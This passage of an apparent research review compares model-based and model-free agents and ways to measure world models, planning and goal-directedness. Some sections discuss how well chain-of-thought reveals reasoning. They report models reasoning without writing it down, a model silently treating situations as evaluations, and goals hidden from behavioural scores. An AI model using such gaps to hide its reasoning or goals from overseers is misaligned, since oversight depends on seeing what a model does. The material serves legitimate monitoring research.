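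A simpler explanation is that the model picks the planet it last saw next to "treasures" and avoids the one it last saw next to "junk". This rule matches the planner in all four cases without using the transition probabilities. It works here because each option had the name of the planet it usually reached, whereas the labels in the original experiment gave no clue to where the options led.

Binz and Schulz warned that GPT-3's choices might depend on how they had worded the task. In a well-known logic puzzle with cards, it gave the right answer until they changed the order of the cards. It also used causal information inconsistently. In one test, they told GPT-3 either that substance A in wine produces both B and C, or that B produces A, which produces C. Adding B by hand should increase the number of casks containing C only in the second case, but GPT-3 made identical predictions for both.

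In 2025 Binz and a larger team trained a model called Centaur to imitate people by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments. They presented it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues dispute this in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), using the two-step task as their main example. Centaur's training data included a version of the task with a story about spaceships, and its developers tested it on data from people who had played a version with a story about magic carpets.

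The score is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the choice a person made, so lower is better. Da Pelo and colleagues compared Centaur's published score with those of general-purpose language models that had no training on the experiment but could retrieve information about the task. The last column gives each score as a typical probability, $e^{-\text{score}}$.

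| Model | Score | Typical probability of the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick with retrieval | 0.54 | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 with retrieval | 0.55 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with retrieval | 0.58 | 56% |
| Hybrid model of model-based and model-free choice | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 without fine-tuning | 0.63 | 53% |
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |

Da Pelo and colleagues argue that if models with no special training fit people nearly as well as Centaur does, a good fit cannot show that Centaur works the way people do. Their comparison is shaky, though, because they estimated probabilities by asking each model for 150 responses per decision, which is not how Centaur's developers obtained its score, and because the retrieved material included reward information for the current trial. When they removed that information, Llama 4 Maverick's score worsened to 0.669 and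 GPT-5.1's to 0.688, barely better than chance.

The criticism holds up without these numbers. Centaur's simulated choices reproduce the human range from mostly model-free to mostly model-based, but its developers trained it on records of people who show that range. Estimating $w$ from its choices therefore mainly recovers a property of its training data. Da Pelo and colleagues are less convincing when they do not count Centaur's structure as evidence of model-based evaluation because it lacks an explicit representation of the transition function. The Sokoban network also lacked one, yet it had learned part of a transition function.

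Brain data do not settle the matter. Centaur's internal activity helped to predict brain scans of people doing the two-step task. Da Pelo and colleagues gave ordinary language models one example of activity levels in 14 brain regions and asked them to write down the levels for each decision. The patterns across regions correlated strongly with real scans, but the levels themselves were far off. A model could achieve such a correlation just by repeating the typical pattern, since some regions are usually more active than others. The Centaur result came from a different method, so this does not refute it, but it shows that a high correlation can mean little.

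### Looking ahead inside the network

Studies of internal activity provide better evidence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 papers, by Lindsey and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues, as evidence that language models select future outputs before they generate the words leading up to them. For instance, a model writing a rhyming couplet might choose the rhyme before it begins the second line. This planning is limited, because the model writes every word itself and does not have to predict how anything else will respond.

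Coding agents do have to predict something outside themselves: whether a program will work. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) trained linear probes on the activity of two language models as they worked through software tasks. The probes predicted whether the current code parsed, whether it passed its tests and whether an edit had broken something. The best result for correctness was an AUC of 0.83, meaning that the probe would rank a random working version above a random faulty one 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

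Other probes predicted the outcome of edits that the agent had not yet made, and did better than chance up to roughly 25 steps ahead. This is limited evidence of planning, because the probes may have detected only that the task was easy, or that the agent already understood the bug and would probably fix it eventually. Either could predict success 25 steps later even if the agent had no plan beyond its next step. Repeating the measurement on many attempts at the same task would remove differences in difficulty. Editing the agent's internal activity, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban, would show whether the agent uses the information that the probes detect.

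In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) intervened on the activity they studied. They report that language models have a small, privileged set of internal representations that they can report verbally and use for flexible reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. This resembles the contrast between goal-directed and habitual control in the brain. But both kinds of processing occur in one network that went through one course of training, so labeling the training model-based or model-free could not distinguish them.

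### Is there one coherent map?

A network can contain many correct facts about its surroundings without combining them into a consistent whole. In a consistent map of a maze, for example, the agent is in exactly one place, and a wall that blocks a path from one side also blocks it from the other.

Some early evidence was encouraging. As Arghal and colleagues recount, Li and colleagues showed in 2023 that a small language model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello formed a representation of the board that influenced its predictions. The network also had to work out how each move changes the board to keep this representation up to date.

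Arghal and colleagues looked for a map in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, while it acted as an agent in a grid. The agent saw the whole grid as text, one token per square, and moved up, down, left or right towards a goal. The researchers made 300 grids, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and from open floors to mazes, and ran the agent ten times on each. They set its reasoning effort to low because otherwise it failed to finish reasoning on the hard grids, even with 10,000 tokens.

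To read the map, they took the network's activity at the end of the prompt, before any written reasoning, and trained probes to predict what was on each square. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe got 39.1% of squares right, while a probe with a hidden layer got 75.7%. A more powerful probe can compute more of the map itself, so this is weaker evidence than the linear probes in Sokoban provided. The decoded maps usually marked the right squares as the agent and the goal, but they also marked several neighbours and often missed walls. Even on the largest grids, the most likely position was on average less than two squares from the true one.

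A map with several agents in it is not coherent, although the incoherence may come from the probe rather than the network. A second experiment used no probes. It hid part of the grid in fog, which cleared permanently wherever the agent came close enough to see. An agent that combined what it had seen into one map would not return to a dead end. But gpt-oss-20b backtracked needlessly, walked into walls and headed for dead ends that it had already uncovered. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model when Arghal and colleagues tested it, made the same mistakes except for walking into walls. Both models reasoned mostly about their next step and hardly ever about their earlier moves. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics and code had not carried over to mazes.

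The decoded map also shows only where things are now, so it is not a world model by itself. An agent that knows exactly what "left" does will still go the wrong way if it misplaces the goal.

### When errors fit the agent's own map

Arghal and colleagues used the decoded maps to study why the agent made mistakes. At each step, they worked out the best moves on the real grid and on the decoded map, and compared both sets with the agent's move.

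| Grid | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Errors that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average over the five sizes, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the agent's own map. This share fell from 88.4% in the most open grids that produced any errors to 37.4% in full mazes.

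An agent's mistaken beliefs about its environment make its goals harder to infer from its behaviour. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that an agent wants to reach a goal on its right, and the agent steps left. The observer assumes that an agent with this goal would step left only 5% of the time, and one with some other goal 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, confidence in the original goal drops to 47%. Suppose the observer then learns that agents of this kind wrongly believe the goal is on their left 30% of the time, and that when they do, they step left 90% of the time. The probability of the step under the original goal is then $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.305$, so the step is much weaker evidence of a different goal, and confidence falls only from 90% to 85%. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Bellot, Richens and Everitt that such gaps between an agent's world model and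 its environment strictly limit what anyone can learn about its goals from behaviour.

If an observer can assume that an agent has any map, they can explain any failure as a reasonable move on a false map. Lu and colleagues showed this by constructing false models that made bad behaviour look good. Measuring the map separately prevents this if the measurement captures what the agent acts on, but the evidence that it does is mixed. By the figures above, about 213 of every 1,000 moves on the 15 × 15 grids were errors, and the decoded map accounts for 128 of them. But it also implies that about 130 of the agent's correct moves were mistakes. Per 1,000 moves on the 7 × 7 grids, it accounts for 13 errors and wrongly classifies about 85 correct moves as mistakes. At every grid size, the real grid predicted the agent's moves at least slightly better than the decoded map did.

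Arghal and colleagues think this is because they reduced a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several likely positions for each, the maps fitted more of the agent's moves than the real grid did. But allowing more positions also makes any move more likely to count as correct.

Their attempt to change the agent's choices was also inconclusive. They took the model's activity on a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else and inserted it into one layer at a time, which changed none of the 456 actions they tested. Inserting it into every layer at once did change the action, but this is close to showing the model a different grid. The 57.9% therefore shows that many errors are consistent with a mistaken map, but not that the map caused them.

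The agent was also drawn to keys in a way that no map of the grid would explain. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. If two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the agent collected the key 67.3% of the time. An agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests also hoarded keys, but gpt-oss-20b had no such training in these grids. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress from its training data. If they are right, a text-trained agent can begin a task with unintended preferences that its reinforcement learning never rewarded.

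### Reasoning that a model does not write down

In the grid experiments, part of the agent's plan could be decoded from the network's activity before the agent had written any reasoning. At that point, a decoder predicted the first move 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1%. Some of this success may be easy to achieve, since a decoder could predict a straight line from only the rough direction of the goal. After the written reasoning, the decoder predicted the first move 66.5% of the time, but it was less successful than before at predicting five or more moves. The accuracy of the decoded map also fell, from 75% to 60%. The writing seems to have helped the model settle on its next move, while some information about the longer route became harder to decode.

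Better pretraining improves a model's ability to reason without a written chain of thought. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability increases as the base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the pretraining loss. A perplexity of 4 means that the network is on average as uncertain about the next token as if four tokens were equally likely.

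A likely reason is that people often write down conclusions without the steps. A story might mention that Ann is 17 and that her brother, who is twice her age, is 34. To predict "34", the network has to double 17 internally, because the text doesn't show the calculation. Training on many examples like this rewards a network for reasoning between one word and the next. A model can then use the same ability when it acts as an agent, even if no stage of its training aimed at hidden planning.

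OpenAI found that some changes in architecture have the same effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and cites reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs the same layers several times before producing each token. The Sokoban network also made several passes before each move and used them to extend its plan. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers say Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text.

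Unwritten reasoning still leaves traces in a network's activity. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compared a model's answers to questions with and without a hint to identify when it had relied on the hint. Probes on the model's activity at the answer were the most consistent way to detect this reliance, whether the model had reasoned in text or internally. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one network to describe a model's activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as an evaluation without saying so in its output.

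Written reasoning still has some value as evidence. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more closely, regardless of how developers trained them after pretraining. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because a model can solve short problems internally and still depend on written steps for long ones. If models work this way, finding no plan in an agent's written reasoning is fair evidence against a long, complicated plan but poor evidence against a short one.

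## Mechanistic tests that could replace the two labels

Neither the label on an agent's training algorithm nor the text of its reasoning is enough to predict how it will behave in a new situation. Researchers can instead ask five narrower questions about any agent, however it was trained:

- How accurate is its world model, and over which situations?
- Does the agent use that model when it acts?
- How far ahead does it look?
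- What evaluates the outcomes it predicts, and can people change that part independently?
- Does its behaviour adjust to new rewards and to new routes?

An agent can do well on some of these tests and badly on others. MuZero searches with its model before every move but adjusts poorly when a reward changes. An agent with a successor representation can adjust to new rewards without searching.

### How accurate is the world model, and where?

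With an explicit model, researchers can compare predictions directly with what happens. MuZero's model predicts rewards and not future images, so He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured its error in predicting the total reward from a sequence of $h$ actions:

$$\text{error} = \left|\,\sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k\,(r_k - \hat{r}_k)\,\right|$$

Here $r_k$ is the real reward at each step and $\hat{r}_k$ the predicted one. The team trained 20 to 30 agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. The errors were close to zero for short sequences and grew with length. They also grew as the actions became less like those the agent would choose.

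A model can therefore have a good average score on an agent's usual behaviour but still be poor where a planner needs it, on actions the agent has not been taking. If accuracy is measured by reward and nothing in the next five steps earns one, a model that predicts no reward also gets a perfect score, even if it is wrong about everything else.

A network with no explicit model is harder to test. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the turns of taxi rides through Manhattan. The one trained on random rides made legal turns 99% of the time, but a map reconstructed from its output contained many streets that do not exist. The network should also have accepted the same continuations after any two routes that ended at the same intersection and had the same destination,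 but often it did not. Vafa and colleagues concluded that it was far from having learned the street map.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined that network's internal activity and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers found a pattern of activity for each of 4,516 intersections. They inserted one intersection's pattern, gave the network a move, and checked which other pattern grew most. That pattern belonged to the correct next intersection for 76.6% of the streets they tested, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%. They also examined 146 pairs of routes from the consistency test. The network's activity showed the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, even in the 94 pairs that had failed the test.

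The failures instead came from interference between the overlapping patterns for different intersections. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, the pattern for the current intersection weakens, and another can become stronger and lead to an illegal turn. Strengthening the correct pattern or removing the interference made illegal turns much less likely.

This is good evidence that the network has an accurate map, though Beckmann and colleagues averaged out the details of particular rides when they inserted the patterns. Their 76.6% therefore describes what the network can compute under clean conditions, and the network may do worse on a difficult ride.

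### Does the agent use the model when it acts?

The usual test is to change the information inside the agent and see whether its actions change to match. Beckmann and colleagues changed the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to its destination, then checked whether the next turn would reach the destination from there. This worked in at least one ride for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. That standard is lenient, but edits to an unused map would rarely have met it. Bush and colleagues ran a similar test by editing the Sokoban agent's plans, and their random edits showed why a control is necessary.

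An agent can test positive for planning in a well-controlled experiment and still not act on its plan. In chess puzzles where Leela's network overrode its own correct calculation, Sandmann and colleagues found that the effects of look-ahead were only somewhat smaller than in puzzles it solved. In 63.4% of the overridden puzzles, the winning move was still the network's choice until its final processing step replaced it. Researchers should therefore also count how often the agent's final action agrees with its plan.

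For an explicit planner, it seems enough to switch the search off and see whether performance drops. He and colleagues found that MuZero's search clearly improved its play on all three tasks. But the search also relies on a learned value function to score the positions it reaches. When they replaced those scores with rewards simulated by the model, the search no longer beat the plain policy on Breakout. Its earlier advantage there may have come mostly from the value function. (The comparison was a hard one for the model, because the simulations ran for up to 32 steps and its training had covered only five.)

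MuZero's search also depends on its policy, which guides it toward promising moves. Without this guidance, planning with the learned model failed completely on Breakout and the spacecraft task. He et al. think the policy keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. MuZero uses its model mainly to refine the choices its policy already favors.

### How far ahead does the agent look?

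Researchers usually measure how far ahead an agent plans by training probes to predict what it will do one step ahead, then two, and so on, until the probes do no better than chance. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) points out that much of this work fixes the distance in advance. For example, a probe trained to predict text four tokens ahead cannot detect a plan for text ten tokens ahead.

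A probe can also test for the wrong kind of plan. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the Sokoban agent's action up to ten steps ahead, and these did only slightly better than a baseline. The agent did have a plan, but it consists of routes across the board and doesn't specify when the agent will follow each one, so it is usually unclear which route comes next. A long apparent horizon can be misleading too, as it may have been for the coding agents.

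A more direct method is to lengthen the task until the plan fails. On a 40 × 40 Sokoban level, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network's plan faded and could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. After they strengthened the connections that build the plan, it could extend farther.

An explicit planner can use a longer search to compare more moves as well as to look further ahead, so a longer search isn't necessarily deeper. The original MuZero paper, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), reports that in Go the learned model supported searches up to a hundred times longer than those in training. This result still shows that MuZero's model was more dependable in Go than in the tasks He and colleagues studied, so any assessment of the model has to specify the task.

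### What evaluates the outcomes, and can it be changed independently?

A clear positive result would be an edit that makes the agent pursue a different goal without impairing its skills. To make that edit in a plain policy network, researchers first have to find where the network represents the goal.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried this on one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had trained with the cheese in the 5 × 5 region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square, the researchers could predict the agent's choice 82.4% of the time from three distances, such as that from this square to the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing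 "cheese".

About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels track the cheese's position. Replacing the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the agent's most likely move at the separating square in 40% of cases. The move changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often made the agent walk to the matching part of the maze and ignore the real cheese.

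The channels only partly controlled the agent, which sometimes ignored the edited location, especially when that location was far from the usual route to the corner. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the agent's typical probability of taking each step towards the chosen square was 0.647 after an edit to one channel and 0.695 after edits to all 11. Real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than the edits did, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

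Mini and colleagues' edit to these channels has much the same effect as moving the cheese. It changes where the agent goes without changing its interest in cheese or its attraction to the corner. They describe the channels as representing a goal, but showing that people can change the goal itself would require an edit that makes the agent prefer another object while its information about the maze stays correct.

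The taxi network more clearly separates knowledge of the streets from the choice of where to go. Beckmann and colleagues found a pattern of activity, which they call a "goal compass", that encodes the direction of the destination. When they fixed it to a chosen direction, the taxi followed that direction over 12 moves, with a median deviation of 18.1 degrees. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. The knowledge and the choice evidently depend on partly different activity.

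### Does behaviour adjust to new rewards and new routes?

Revaluation tests such as LoCA judge an agent by its behaviour after a change, and the agent passes if it adjusts before it relearns. The change has to make the old behaviour wrong. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) usefully varies rewards and transitions separately for three model-free algorithms in a grid world. But its reward test only reduces the reward for reaching the target and the penalty for hitting an obstacle, each from 10 to 1. The target is still the best place to go, so an agent could succeed without adjusting.

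An agent can also fail for reasons unrelated to adjustment. One of Vafa and colleagues' tests repeatedly forced the taxi to take the legal turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability. When Beckmann and colleagues ran this test, the network made an illegal turn in 25.6% of rides. The damage came from forcing the taxi away from its destination repeatedly, until it was both deep into a ride and far from the end, a situation that had made up about 0.1% of the network's training. Single forced turns disturbed the network's record of its position no more than other turns did, so the failure rate doesn't by itself show that the network was unable to find a new route.

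Success can also be ambiguous if the agent was trained on similar changes, as Wang and colleagues' recurrent network was. A good test would therefore include kinds of change that were absent from training.

### Formal measures of goal-directedness

Some researchers have tried to reduce the question to a single number. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of what an agent will do. One assumes that it pursues some utility function $U$, and the other that it acts at random:

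$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t|s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\right)\right]$$

The policy $\pi_\beta$ describes an agent that pursues $U$ with consistency $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ it acts at random, and at higher values it chooses the best action more reliably. $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. The formula uses whichever $\beta$ predicts the real agent best.

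In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares, and cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting $\pi_\beta$ does the same, so the average log probability of the mouse's actions is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$. Random guessing gives $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has the maximum, 0.69. (So does a mouse that always avoids it, because $\beta$ can be negative.)

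MEG depends on the situations in which researchers measure it, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the cheese was always on the right in training and the mouse learned to go right. In training, its MEG is 0.69 both for getting cheese and for being on the right. Once the cheese can be on either side, its MEG for getting cheese drops to 0, while its MEG for being on the right stays at 0.69. Researchers could then tell from MEG that the mouse had learned the wrong goal, but they could also tell by watching it.

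The result also depends on which variables the utility function covers. Any deterministic agent has the maximum MEG for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, so measuring a language model's MEG with a utility function over its own output would be uninformative. Because MEG depends only on behaviour, a lookup table and a planner that make the same choices have the same MEG.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate goal-directedness from ability. They measure what share of its abilities a model puts to use:

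$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full ability}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

A model's result at full ability can be estimated by testing it on each part of a task separately, then simulating how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part equally well. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, whose heights it can measure only roughly. If random choices give 15 cm on average, its measuring skill should allow 18 cm, and it reaches 17 cm, then it gains 2 of the 3 cm possible over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 2/3.

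Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025, and most scored below 1 on some tasks. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable about them. But it covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model quietly pursuing another goal could get a low, falsely reassuring score.

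Behaviour alone is also a limited guide to what an agent will do in new environments. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on such predictions, assuming that a world model guides the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard add that any score of goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits the system, which is a fair description of MEG.

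One response is to combine behavioural measures with evidence from inside the agent, as Arghal and colleagues did with a language model in grid worlds. They also found no significant change in the agent's performance when they rotated, reflected or transposed the grids, so its mistakes did not come from a bias toward particular layouts.

### Five agents compared

In the table, M marks a measured result and I marks an inference from the agent's design or from indirect evidence. The column for language model agents combines results from different models, mainly gpt-oss-20b.

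| Question | Q-learning table | Successor representation | MuZero | Sokoban agent | Language model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How accurate is its world model? | It has none (I) | Covers only visits under its old policy (I) | Good for a few familiar steps, worse beyond them (M) | Covers moving and pushing boxes (M) | Rough map of a grid (M), broad knowledge of consequences (I) |
| Does it use the model to act? | No (I) | Yes, by looking up predictions (I) | Yes, in its search (M) | Yes, mainly for boxes (M) | Unclear; editing one layer at a time changed no moves (M) |
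| How far ahead does it look? | It does not look ahead (I) | As far as its discount factor allows (I) | Errors grow within 5 to 10 steps in simple tasks (M) | About 10 to 15 squares (M) | A few moves before it writes (M), further in writing (I) |
| What evaluates outcomes? | Values that combine rewards and dynamics (I) | A separate list of rewards, easy to replace (I) | Separate outputs for reward and value, trained together with the model (I) | Activity that targets raise and obstacles lower (M) | Unknown |
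| Does it adjust to new rewards? | No (M) | Often (M), but not always if the best route changes (I) | Partly (M) | Probably not (I) | Sometimes, if told (I) |
| Does it adjust to new routes? | No (I) | No (I) | Probably not without retraining (I) | To new walls, in some examples (M); probably not to new rules (I) | Sometimes, if told (I) |

The Sokoban agent resembles MuZero more than it resembles the Q-learner, even though the Sokoban agent and the Q-learner are both labeled model-free. Most of the gaps are in the last two rows. Researchers have studied the Sokoban agent's planning in great detail, but it seems they haven't tested what it does when a target loses its value.

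### The case for keeping the labels

All five questions require a trained agent, and most require months of work on its internal activity. A company deciding how to train a warehouse robot has no agent to study yet, but it knows which algorithms it is considering, so it can apply the two labels without extra work.

The two labels also carry some information. A model-based algorithm often needs less data if its model captures regularities in the environment, as Young and colleagues' experiments showed. If a planner has a separate reward model, that model is an obvious place for designers to look for a wrong goal and correct it.

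The best experimental support for the labels comes from *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, in which Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained four agents on Sokoban. Two of them, MuZero and Thinker, plan explicitly, and Thinker also learns how to use its own world model. The other two were a DRC, the kind of agent whose plans Bush and colleagues later decoded, and IMPALA, an ordinary actor-critic agent that Chung and colleagues classed as non-planning. A separate network then tried to predict each agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right.

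This network succeeded 40% of the time for MuZero when given only the current board and action, and 87% of the time when also given the line of play that MuZero had explored most. Thinker's plans helped about as much. The internal activity of the DRC and IMPALA gave only a moderate improvement.

Explicit plans made an agent much easier to predict. The comparison may underrate the DRC, because its plan leaves open which route it will follow next. It was also trained for only 25 million steps, compared with a billion in Guez and colleagues' experiments.

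Chung and colleagues then tried a method that requires no readable plan. They ran the DRC and IMPALA for five steps in a learned simulator and gave the results to the predicting network, which then predicted actions better than it had from the explicit planners' plans. But when they made the simulators and world models less accurate, prediction accuracy generally fell less for the explicit planners. A readable plan is therefore most valuable where good simulators are hard to build, as they are for driving on real roads.

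Another advantage of explicit models is that designers can train them to track details they care about, even if those details don't affect reward. The researchers painted one empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would step on it within five moves. The internal activity of the DRC and IMPALA did not help, probably because the colour had no effect on reward and the agents ignored it. Chung and colleagues had MuZero track such details by giving it a model that predicts the whole board, which its standard model does not.

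These benefits depend on the agent using its model to choose actions. Dreamer does not search when it acts, so it produces no plan for people to read. The label "model-based" would be more informative if people always specified when the agent uses its model.

### Has any criterion predicted a failure in advance?

In small environments, measurements of a world model have predicted failures of skill. Lu and colleagues' check on individual transitions showed where their maze agent would have trouble. Taufeeque and colleagues predicted from the Sokoban agent's mechanism that they could make it take the longer of two paths, a harmless failure, and then did so. Most other results explained failures that were already known. Beckmann and colleagues, for instance, explained mistakes that Vafa and colleagues had reported two years earlier.

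*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) has come closest to predicting wrong *goals*. Brown and Young used PPO to train 298 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Many of the agents then trained on a second object. Brown and Young tested each agent with 276 pairs of objects, including some with colours and shapes that had never appeared in training, and recorded which object it reached first.

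The preferences were surprisingly consistent. For agents trained without distracting objects, giving each object one score based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second.

To predict these preferences, Brown and Young simulate how training changes the value of each feature. In a simplified version, suppose that training on a red cross gives it a value of 5, and that shape counts four times as much as colour. The cross shape then accounts for 4 and the colour red for 1. Faced with a black cross and a red ring, the agent should prefer the cross with probability

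$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4-1)}} \approx 0.95$$

The full method has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all the agents. When Brown and Young fitted these only to agents with one stage of training, the method also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages, and better than the alternatives they tried. This was a prediction about a kind of training not used in the fitting, although the agents already existed. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well.

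The method uses an agent's training history and the behaviour of similar agents, not measurements of internal activity, so it does not show that any of the five questions can predict a wrong goal. It does not support the two labels either, because all 298 agents learned with the same model-free algorithm and still ended up with very different preferences. Brown and Young hope to extend the method to language models, which also train in several stages, but so far they have tested it only on mazes, with one algorithm and one type of network.
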